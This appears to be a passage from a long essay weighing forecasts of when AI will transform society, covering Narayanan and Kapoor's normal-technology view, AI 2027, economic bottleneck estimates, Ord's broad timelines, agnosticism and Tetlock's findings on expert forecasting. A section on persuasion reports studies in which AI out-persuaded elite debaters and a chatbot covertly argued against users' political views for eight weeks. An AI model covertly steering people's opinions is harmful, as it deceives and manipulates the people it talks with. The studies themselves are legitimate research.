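*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025), which takes the opposing view, argues that such tools are a poor guide because doctors no longer wait for their hospitals to adopt AI. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) cites a survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys can't have been measuring the same thing, and neither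 shows how often AI changed a patient's treatment, which we would need to know to forecast its impact.

### The position in November 2026

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement, and that they had barely discussed it because it would not remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. Fourteen months later, writing with Rishi Bommasani, they gave it much more attention. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, take the automation of AI research seriously, and list measuring progress towards it first on their research agenda.

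They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace of AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This agrees with METR's finding that models design poor evaluations. However, developers will soon replace the models tested, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly.

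The new essay also criticises people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, it objects to people resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. It aims to find out which obstacles society could remove. If society removes them, AI's effects will arrive sooner. None of the essay's four opening theses gives a number of years, so the claim about decades still rests on the 2025 argument.

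That argument is hard to test against news about AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled when disappointment with GPT-5 in 2025 brought them new supporters, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities advance rapidly. They wrote that, by the same reasoning, a breakthrough should not count against them. They concede that many readers find the thesis almost tautological. It becomes testable when they say how slow the effects will be, but testing it then requires adoption and economic data, which take years to accumulate.

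### Bottlenecks in the economy

Economists have a more general reason to expect slow effects. As with coding in AI research, when some tasks become extremely cheap, the rest make up most of the cost. If AI can do tasks that account for 30% of all costs, and makes them ten times cheaper, total costs fall from 100 to 73. Another tenfold reduction in the cost of those tasks lowers the total only to 70.3. Further gains then have to come from AI learning to do other tasks, or from people finding new uses for the cheap ones.

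*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes work by the economist Daron Acemoglu and others on how sectors where innovation lags hold back every sector that relies on them. In many fields, including AI research, finding new ideas also takes more resources than it used to.

Acemoglu used the task-based argument to estimate AI's effect on productivity in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on each. About 20% of tasks were exposed to AI, and he assumed that firms could profitably automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average saving of a little over 14%, productivity would rise by only about 0.66% over the decade.

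Acemoglu's estimate depends heavily on its inputs. If AI affected half of all tasks and saved half the cost of each, the same multiplication would give 25% over ten years, or about 2.3% a year. He based his inputs on what AI could do in the early 2020s and left out any large effect on scientific discovery. His estimate is reasonable for a modest technology, but it is a poor guide to the effects of AI that can finish a week's work on its own.

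More recent data show that AI has so far had a small effect on the economy as a whole. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what US output would have been without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on them exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which do not add to US output. The boom had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

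A figure that circulated a year earlier sounds much larger. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. He got that share by arithmetic from the national accounts, and said at the time that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would probably have produced some growth elsewhere.

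Both figures concern spending on building AI, so they don't show how useful it is. Productivity is better evidence of usefulness, and Furman sees early signs of a productivity gain that are "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also found a small effect, and think the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank CSIS, concludes that productivity growth of about 2.5% stops looking like a technology boom after adjustment for how intensively firms were using their capacity.

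Individual workers often gain much more from AI than the economy does. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found larger effects in experiments and among online freelancers than in national labour data, and suggested that firms need time to retrain staff and reorganise. Sarma and colleagues point out that national figures may be weak because AI is spreading slowly, or because firms are in the early part of a "productivity J-curve", when they pay to reorganise before they see the benefit. Carollo and colleagues expect large and lasting productivity gains eventually. The small effects to date are therefore evidence against forecasts of a boom by 2026, but they don't show how long large gains will take to arrive.

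### Ege Erdil's later date

Some people with long timelines think that AI itself will need decades to reach the required level. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, argued that remote work would probably be fully automated around 2045. He expected AI to remain weak in areas such as carrying out long projects coherently. He also doubted that AI could improve itself through software alone, because researchers need chips for experiments and data from the outside world.

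By November 2026 Erdil put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Such AI could presumably do remote work, so his chance of AI *able* to automate remote work by then should be at least as high. If his median date for that were still 2045, he would be putting at least 20% on roughly two years and at most 30% on the following sixteen or so. Someone could believe that if, for instance, they expected the rapid growth in computing power to end around 2030. It seems more likely that his median is now earlier than 2045, though the 20% figure is not enough to be sure.

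### Doubts about the capabilities themselves

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes short timelines for a different reason. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that larger neural networks would not learn to reason reliably and that developers would have to combine them with explicit rules and logic. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would still hold if AI reasoned very well, whereas Marcus's depended on the methods of the time falling short.

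Those methods have gone much further than his title suggested. AI now solves nearly all of FrontierMath, and Carollo and colleagues cite OpenAI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Marcus has attributed earlier advances partly to giving neural networks symbolic tools, such as the ability to run code, as he had recommended. He has a point, but adding those tools did not delay progress much, and a forecaster who expected progress to stall in 2022 would have done badly. His complaint about reliability has held up better, and even people who expect transformative AI soon worry that it will keep making bizarre mistakes on easy tasks.

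### The prediction about persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made one prediction about AI's abilities that researchers could test soon. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that chance limits performance at many real-world tasks, and that skilled people are already close to the limit. Since then, AI has narrowed its gap with the best human forecasters, and researchers have gathered a large body of evidence on persuasion.

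In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions in text chats with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters helped choose the topics, were paid for their preparation time and could win cash prizes. The researchers measured how much each conversation changed people's agreement on a scale from 0 to 100.

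| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters against AI held to human speed and message length | 0.0 |

The elite debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, so AI was about one and a half times as effective. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

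Taken literally, the prediction remains open after these experiments. Giving to a children's charity costs money, but many people do it gladly, an objection Narayanan and Kapoor had already made to an earlier test. Nobody in these experiments had to do something harmful to themselves. The prediction also allowed the human side to use simple automated tools, while the debaters had to write their own replies.

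The reasoning behind it has held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor had contrasted such tasks with chess, where a computer's speed gives it a decisive advantage, but speed also mattered a great deal in these conversations. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI produced 294 words almost at once, and its lead disappeared when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. Human persuaders were evidently not close to the limit of how persuasive a text conversation can be.

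Other evidence supports their broader point that ability in an experiment need not become influence in society. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on a universal basic income. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. One openly persuasive conversation had about ten times the effect, which suggests that a persuasive AI still needs people to discuss the issue with it directly.

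### What the two sides agreed to expect

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three people who helped write *AI 2027*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived. They defined this as AI that learns, adapts, works independently and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

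All five thought this would probably not happen before 2029. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Yet none would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They also thought that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would not yet make scientific discoveries independently.

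If both sides expected AI to spread gradually before strong AGI, then both predicted small effects on GDP in 2026, and observing them gives little reason to prefer either view. *AI 2027* predicts that the break from this gradual pace will come later, when AI takes over AI research.

Parts of the agreement already look out of date. Lifland signed it, but a year later at least one member of his group thought AI would more likely than not beat top experts before 2028, contrary to the shared expectation. The Navier–Stokes result also came much sooner than the line about discoveries would suggest, though people could dispute whether mathematics counts as science and how independently the AI worked.

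In the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their slower view will have failed or lost its usefulness if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Evidence of rapid progress in AI's abilities does count against this second forecast, because the forecast is about what AI will be able to do, not just how slowly AI will spread.

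### Could AI remove the bottlenecks itself?

People with short timelines reply that firms took decades to reorganise around electricity because people had to do the reorganising, and electric motors couldn't help them plan it. Sufficiently capable AI, they argue, could study a firm's procedures, write the software that connects its systems, train its staff and learn the job as it went along. Sarma and colleagues note that, if so, today's productivity figures are weak evidence of what would happen after AGI.

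The AI Futures Project adds that the boldest adopters will set the pace. Its forecast depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their newest models, so a hospital's caution would not slow AI research. The AI this research produces could then help remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

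Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits lie outside the AI system, so better design will not remove them. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks, because reform requires many institutions to act together. In law, they argue, competition can cancel out the gains, as when both sides in a dispute use AI to do more work and neither ends up better off.

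They also doubt that a company could build strong AGI in the laboratory at all. It would have to learn from the real world, which would limit how fast it learned, as happened with self-driving cars. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so driving itself doesn't require decades of practice. Self-driving cars took decades because AI learned so little from each mile, and future AI may learn much more from the same experience. The slow progress of past AI is therefore weak evidence of a permanent limit.

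The reply is strongest where the obstacle is a shortage of skilled labour. AI that can connect old databases or rewrite a company's procedures makes that work cheap. The reply is weaker where the delay comes from waiting for a physical result or someone's permission. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however intelligent its designers are, unless regulators accept another kind of evidence. AI could therefore transform software, research and warfare within a few years of reaching that level, while new medicines still took most of a decade to reach patients.

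## The case for holding no firm view yet

People with short timelines and people with long timelines both think they know roughly when AI will transform society. Others think the evidence can't support either claim, but they disagree about what to do instead. They could spread probability across many dates, leave the question open without favouring any answer, or refuse to discuss the distant future at all. All three positions are called agnosticism about AI, but a good objection to one may not apply to the others.

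### Broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates rather than have short or long timelines, because "there just isn't enough evidence to pin it down". He forecasts the arrival of AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. His median date is 2038, but he gives a 10% chance that such AI will arrive within three years and a 10% chance that it will take more than a century.

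When Ord wrote, earlier in 2026, even Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had a wide distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He thought 2028 was the most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030 and his 80% interval ended after 2050. Ord divided this distribution by US presidential terms, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% in all later terms. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have had a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

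Ord suspects that much of the disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar probability distributions. One person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another replies that it will more probably take ten or twenty. Ord agrees with both. He also points out that the 2023 forecasts from Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil overlapped a good deal despite very different medians, and that Kokotajlo has since moved his dates later and Erdil has moved his earlier.

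Kokotajlo then changed his dates again. In November, he and the other forecasters in Lifland's group gave chances ranging from 35% to 65% that AI would beat top experts before 2028. A forecaster at 35% can still spread the remaining probability over decades, but one at 65% holds a strong view, because most of the probability falls within the next fourteen months. Ord can therefore no longer cite everyone who expects short timelines as an example of wide uncertainty.

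Vague definitions are another reason for a wide spread. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which is clear from the valley but thickens so gradually that hikers can't say when they entered it. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing AI already counted as AGI, and Ord, who sets the bar higher, agrees that this is debatable. He still thinks the concept is useful for planning. But if someone gives AGI a 45% chance by 2030 on a loose definition and 20% on a strict one, the gap comes from the definitions, not from different views of how fast AI will improve. More evidence about AI wouldn't close it, so the forecaster should give both numbers and both definitions.

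### Disagreement between equally informed people

Philosophers call people *epistemic peers* if they have equally good evidence and judgement on a question. Ord's main argument is that a narrow forecast requires you to think your peers are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly than you do, even though each of two peers would be the one who sees it more clearly half the time. The people who disagree about AI also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all of their evidence.

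The simplest response to disagreement among experts is to average their forecasts. If one expert gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance and another gives it 20%, someone who trusts them equally would say 40%. Averaging whole probability distributions the same way gives one that covers every expert's dates, so it is usually wide even when each expert's forecast is narrow.

Averaging can also give the wrong answer. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, study separate evidence, and each arrive at 70%. Their average is 70%, but each has found evidence that is 7/3 times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. Together, their evidence makes the odds 49 to 9, or 84%. If they had both reached 70% by reading the same METR report, 70% would be right. The correct combined forecast therefore depends on how much separate evidence the experts have, and the forecasters with the shortest timelines share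 much of theirs.

It is also hard to decide who counts as a peer. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether AI could keep improving its own software without many more chips. Someone who has studied that question closely and found a mistake on one side has good reason to give that side less weight. Ord's advice, which is for "most of us", is less suited to the few who have done this work.

Deferring to other people can also turn into *herding*, in which forecasters copy one another and appear to agree. Suppose three people's private forecasts are 60%, 30% and 30%, which average 40%. The first publishes 60%. The second moves halfway from 30% towards that figure and publishes 45%. The third moves halfway from 30% towards the average of the two published figures and publishes about 41%. The published forecasts average 49%, and the gap between the highest and lowest has shrunk from 30 points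 to 19, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

The first forecaster's estimate carries 62.5% of the weight in that published average, only because it came first. Forecasters can avoid this imbalance by publishing the estimates they reached before seeing anyone else's and letting readers combine them.

### Suspending judgement

Someone who suspends judgement does not have to spread probability over dates. In *Suspended judgment*, the philosopher Jane Friedman argued that suspension is an attitude, not just the absence of a belief. Having no beliefs about AGI is not enough to make something neutral about it.

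Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, adds that people suspend judgement about questions, whereas they believe statements. We say that someone suspends judgement about *whether* AGI will arrive by 2030, but it is ungrammatical to say they suspend judgement *that* it will. She also points out that people can suspend judgement about what the Earth's core is made of without having heard of sulphur, so they can't be taking an attitude to each possible answer. Forecasters can likewise suspend judgement about what kind of AI system will first count as AGI without having thought of every possibility. The right answer may involve a method nobody has thought of yet, and a forecaster can allow for such a method but can't assign a probability to that specific method.

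Friedman compares suspending judgement to being curious. A curious person wants an answer, even if they aren't doing anything to find one, and it makes no sense to be curious about something you already know. By her account, someone who has stopped caring when AGI will arrive isn't suspending judgement about it.

Some people suspend judgement because they expect better evidence soon. McGrath, in *Being Neutral*, considers a patient whose doctor has ordered a test on some spots on the skin. Similar spots have always been harmless, which suggests that these are too, but the patient has a good reason to put off judgement because the test will settle the matter in a few days. McGrath reserves the word "suspension" for putting off judgement. He uses "agnosticism" for a neutral attitude to the question itself, and argues that only the present evidence bears on whether agnosticism is justified.

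On 16 August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported that their AI timelines had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, they moved their forecast dates much earlier, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Anyone who knew in August that such an assessment was coming had a reason to delay a final judgement, but no reason to set their probabilities at 50% in the meantime.

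Evidence that hasn't arrived can't justify changing a probability. Suppose a forecaster's probability is 40%, and they expect a report that is equally likely to be encouraging or discouraging. If an encouraging report would raise the probability to 60%, a discouraging one must lower it to 20%, because today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to hold later. A forecaster who expects the report to raise the probability on average should raise it now.

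At least in ordinary speech, a person can suspend judgement about a claim and still have a credence in it. Someone who gives AGI by 2040 a 40% chance would probably say that they neither believe nor disbelieve it will come by then. Philosophers disagree about whether suspending judgement is anything more than having a middling credence like this one. Friedman has argued that it is, because rationality sometimes requires a credence of 0 in a claim but still permits suspending judgement about it. *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) replies that her argument relies on two different notions of rationality. Whoever is right, a person who says "I suspend judgement" has told us about their beliefs but not how likely they think the event is.

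A more sceptical reason for suspending judgement is that no established group of experts studies the question. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sympathised with people who found the discussion small and insular and wanted to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts had examined the claims. But he argued that the best way to find a fatal flaw in a claim is to publish it and let people attack it. If everyone ignored claims that lacked a consensus, no true claim could ever gain one. These are good reasons to investigate and publish forecasts of AI, but they don't make the published probabilities reliable.

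### Tyler Cowen's radical agnosticism

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the longer-term results of a radical new technology. Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw that the printing press would help bring about the scientific revolution and spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. People were no better at foreseeing the effects of fire or fossil fuels. Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism", treating every specific scenario as fairly unlikely.

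Cowen was mainly answering people who fear that AI will kill everyone. He called AI "a truly major, transformational technological advance" and expected great upheavals, "probably pretty soon". He was agnostic about what AI will do to the world, and someone with very short timelines could share that agnosticism. His position therefore gives little support to people who say that nobody can tell whether the transformation will take three years or thirty.

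For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* objects that Cowen had also thought recent AI progress impossible to predict, yet some of the people building AI predicted it. This would be stronger evidence if we knew how many others in the field made equally confident predictions that failed, since a few of any large group of forecasters will be right by luck. Cowen's main claim was also about AI's effects on society, so correctly predicting what AI can do would not refute it.

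Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the same distinction in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They write that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like" was remarkably accurate about the technology. Its predictions about social effects, they add, were mostly wrong even in direction, as he later conceded. They say AI's social impacts three to five years ahead would be "anyone's guess" even if AI stopped improving. An agnostic could therefore reasonably be fairly confident about next year's models but much less confident about how people will use them.

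### Declining to describe distant years

Narayanan and Kapoor also refuse to describe the world beyond the period their original essay covers. AI in that period is already far more advanced than it is today. They argue that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial society would be like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They expect to be able to predict further ahead once the world they describe has arrived.

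Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, object to numerical probabilities as well as scenarios. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls such estimates "pseudo-quantification", meaning that a number makes speculation look like measurement. It also points out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about an alien invasion. But a government that ignores aliens is acting as though an invasion were very unlikely. It still needs a probability, and leaving it unstated makes the assumption harder for others to check.

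They say they see no need to look further ahead because they reject a "fast takeoff", in which AI rapidly improves far beyond human ability. But that is itself a forecast. Someone who gives a fast takeoff even a 20% chance has reason to try to imagine the equivalents of the electricity and computers in the analogy, since they might be only a few years away. The research plans that Kapoor and colleagues announced in November suggest that they now treat self-improving AI as a more open question.

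An author with nothing useful to say about 2060 can reasonably decline to write about it, but readers can't infer from that choice of subject how likely the author thinks any outcome is.

### Uncertainty does not imply safety

Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, answered Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to say that we have no idea what will happen and conclude that everything will be fine. Alexander thinks people had already made the same mistake about timelines. They had no idea when advanced AI would arrive, so they assumed it was far away.

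Alexander tries three ways of turning Cowen's essay into a better argument. One is that new technologies have never killed everyone, so AI probably won't either. In response, Alexander asks what we should think if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, since we have no record of earlier starships to consult. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of farming, but about a dozen early human species were replaced by more intelligent successors. The first comparison suggests a risk near 0% and the second near 100%, so someone has to argue for using one over the other.

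Alternatively, Cowen might mean that extinction is only one of many possibilities. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium from us or convert us to their religion. But listing a hundred outcomes doesn't give each of them a 1% chance. If it did, anyone could lower the estimated danger by inventing more harmless outcomes. Or he might mean that we should treat a danger as zero until someone proves it. Alexander compares this to doctors saying early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet done a study.

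These are good replies to anyone who argues in those ways, but Cowen had other reasons for going ahead with AI. He thought the stable world of recent decades was ending anyway, that AI could bring immense benefits, and that waiting would let China take the lead. He doesn't commit the fallacy here, but he does have to foresee a good deal, including that AI's good effects will "considerably outweigh the bad", and it is hard to see how a radical agnostic could know that.

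The same objection applies to people who want to restrict AI. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that some restrictions would increase the danger. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could know this if forecasts are so unreliable. He added that uncertainty didn't show that restricting AI was right either. Ord's example is a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't assume that it won't erupt just because the experts also consider that outcome credible.

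### The indifference problem

Alexander also says that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, you should give it a probability of 50%. His example is whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", two words he made up. This rule is harder to apply to dates. If we gave 50% to AGI arriving in the next ten years, 50% to the ten years after that and 50% to any later time, the total would be 150%. Alexander could reply that we know at most one of these can be true, so we aren't totally uncertain. But then we need some other way to divide the probability among them.

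The *principle of indifference* tells us to treat possibilities equally when we have no reason to favour any of them. Unfortunately, the answer depends on how we list the possibilities:

| What the forecaster treats impartially | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|
| AGI arrives within ten years, or it doesn't | 50% |
| AGI arrives in one of the next ten decades | 10% |
| AGI takes 1 to 10 years, or 10 to 100 years | 50% |
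| Each year of AI research since 1956 was a failed attempt | 12% |
| Each unit of research effort was a failed attempt, and the next decade will bring as much effort as all the years before | About 50% |

The last two rows use a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *n* failures, the chance that the next *m* attempts also fail is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1). After 70 years of failure, the chance of ten more is 71 ÷ 81, or 88%, so the chance of success within those ten years is 12%. When *m* equals *n* and both are large, the chance of success is close to one half.

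Karnofsky reported a forecast of transformative AI that used only how long people had been trying to build it, how much they had invested, and the fact that they hadn't succeeded. Its central estimates were an 8% chance by 2036 and 20% by 2100. A survey of AI researchers implied roughly 20% and 70% by the same years for AI that could match people. The first forecast leaves out almost everything we know about what AI can do, which makes it less informed but no more neutral.

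Some rows in the table are still better than others. Companies are putting far more work into AI now than anyone did in the 1960s, so counting effort makes more sense than counting years. But this argument relies on evidence, so it goes beyond the principle of indifference.

A wide distribution also implies firm claims about particular dates. Ord's distribution for the arrival of transformative AI spans a hundred years, but it still gives a 90% chance that it won't arrive in the next three. Someone who spread the probability evenly over a century would give 97%, and Kokotajlo would give much less. All three might say they take the uncertainty seriously, but at most one of their probabilities can be right.

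### Imprecise credences

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ask for a single probability. Adam Elga argues against them in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), but he begins with an example that supports their view.

The philosopher James Joyce thinks the proper response to unspecific evidence is an *imprecise credence*, which is a range of probabilities instead of an exact one. Elga, who quotes Joyce, gives the example of a stranger in the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, so one might give a range, such as 10% to 80%. The economist John Maynard Keynes held a similar view about the price of copper in twenty years' time and about when a new invention would become obsolete. He saw "no scientific basis on which to form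 any calculable probability whatever".

Ranges also suit forecasters whose numbers change when they think again. A commenter on the spring update by Kokotajlo and colleagues compared their medians with the group's, then corrected the comparison after a closer look. They admitted, "My views aren't that stable on reflection".

Elga argues that perfectly rational people would nevertheless always have exact probabilities. Suppose someone offers you two bets on a claim, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. You know in advance that you will be offered both, you will learn nothing new between them, and you care only about the money. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars on average and bet B is worth 25*p* − 10.

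| Probability of the claim | Average gain from bet A | Average gain from bet B | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | −$7.50 | $5 |
| 45% | $3.75 | $1.25 | $5 |
| 80% | −$5 | $10 | $5 |

Bet A is worth taking if the probability is below 60%, and bet B if it is above 40%. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so nobody with an exact probability would refuse both bets. But for someone with a range of 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end and bad at the other. The range seems to permit refusing bet A and then bet B, which means giving up a guaranteed $5.

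Elga considers several ways to avoid this. One is to bet as if your probability were 45%, the midpoint of the range. But then a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true would be worth exactly $45 to you, and evidence too thin for an exact probability should also be too thin for an exact price. Another is to narrow your range to 60–80% after refusing bet A, which would lead you to accept bet B. But refusing a bet isn't evidence about the claim, just as putting on a raincoat doesn't make rain more likely.

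You could also plan to accept bet B if you refuse bet A. Elga replies that when you come to bet B, the possible gains and losses are the same whether or not anyone offered you bet A. He sees no reason why the earlier offer should matter if you care only about money.

The argument assumes that refusing both bets is irrational. Elga admits that he has no further argument for this, and the philosopher Isaac Levi accepted that a rational person could refuse both. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable series of decisions and that Elga assumes too much. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks Elga has not proved his case. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails if an imprecise credence is a kind of vagueness, like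 that of the word "tall", which has no exact cutoff height.

In the table, taking both bets is worth $5 more than taking neither at every probability in the range, so a person who considers the two offers together has a clear reason not to refuse both. That reason is easy to miss when considering each bet separately. A government could make the same mistake by rejecting one programme because AI might arrive late and another because it might arrive early, when the two together would have been worthwhile in either case.

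Ranges therefore remain a reasonable way to admit that a number is rough, provided that people who use them consider their decisions as a set. However, a range doesn't have a Brier score until the forecaster picks a number from it, and a very wide range can be consistent with almost any outcome.

### A rule for belief

A wide distribution also gives people a way to update on new evidence, as a good rule for belief should. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. Suppose he then saw evidence three times as likely if it will arrive in that time as if it won't. His odds would rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. He and others could debate whether "three times" was right, so their disagreement would be about a specific number.

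A range of 10% to 80% would move to about 25% to 92% on the same evidence. A range of 1% to 99% would move only to about 3% to 99.7%, which still rules out almost nothing. Someone who suspends judgement or refuses to discuss the question has no number to revise.

Of the three positions, only holding a wide distribution works as a general rule for what to believe about when transformative AI will arrive. Someone who follows it can still suspend judgement on whether AGI will come by 2035, neither believing nor disbelieving it, and can decline to write about 2060. But they also need to justify the shape of their distribution, because a wide distribution isn't necessarily impartial.

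The rule allows some people to be more confident than others. A forecaster with separate evidence, or a good reason to think the other side has made a mistake, can defend a narrower distribution than Ord's. How much narrower depends partly on how often experts with similar reasons have been right before.

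## How well experts have forecast other technologies

People often make long-range forecasts of technology but seldom check them later. In the most famous test of expert forecasting, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting political and economic predictions from 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on such trends. Sceptics cite his results against experts of every kind, so it matters whether those results apply to technology.

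### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock asked experts for probabilities on questions about the stability of multi-ethnic states, the growth of emerging markets, the risk of war and much else. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, count 82,361 forecasts by 2003. Tetlock counts about 29,000, probably because he counts each answer once, while they count the probability of each possible outcome separately.

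He compared the experts with well-informed non-experts and with simple rules. The experts barely beat the non-experts, if at all. When he sorted outcomes into "better", "same" and "worse", the experts often did worse than someone who gave all three the same probability.

An expert can know a good deal and still score worse than someone who gives every outcome equal probability. Suppose an expert always gives 80% to one of three outcomes and 10% to each of the others, and the favoured outcome happens half the time. Guessing would pick the right outcome only a third of the time, but the expert's average Brier score is 0.253, worse than the 0.222 from giving each outcome one-third. The expert would have to be right 57% of the time to match that score. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock called serious overconfidence the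 book's major finding.

Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that rules that projected the recent past forward also beat the experts, and that statistical models beat the experts by much more. In a passage in *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, Tetlock estimated that the best human forecasters could hardly predict more than 20% of the variation in outcomes. The statistical models explained 47% on average.

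The experts' style of thinking mattered more than their expertise. Tetlock, borrowing labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, called those who explain the world with one big theory *hedgehogs* and those who draw on many ideas and sources *foxes*. Hedgehogs forecast less accurately, and according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, their disadvantage was greatest on long-term forecasts in their own field. They also learned less from surprises. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that foxes changed their beliefs about 59% as much as the laws of probability required, and hedgehogs 19%. If an event should have cut someone's confidence from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have ended up at about 62% and a typical hedgehog at about 74%. Someone who answers every question about AI with a single theory, such as the research feedback loop or slow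 diffusion, is a hedgehog.

Hedgehogs can still be useful to people who listen to several of them. Tschoegl, who once forecast the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, noticed that his clients wanted a range of opinions as well as a best guess. He and Armstrong suggest consulting four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, then averaging their six forecasts. The average of Tetlock's hedgehogs was close to the average of his foxes, so the main danger is listening to only one hedgehog.

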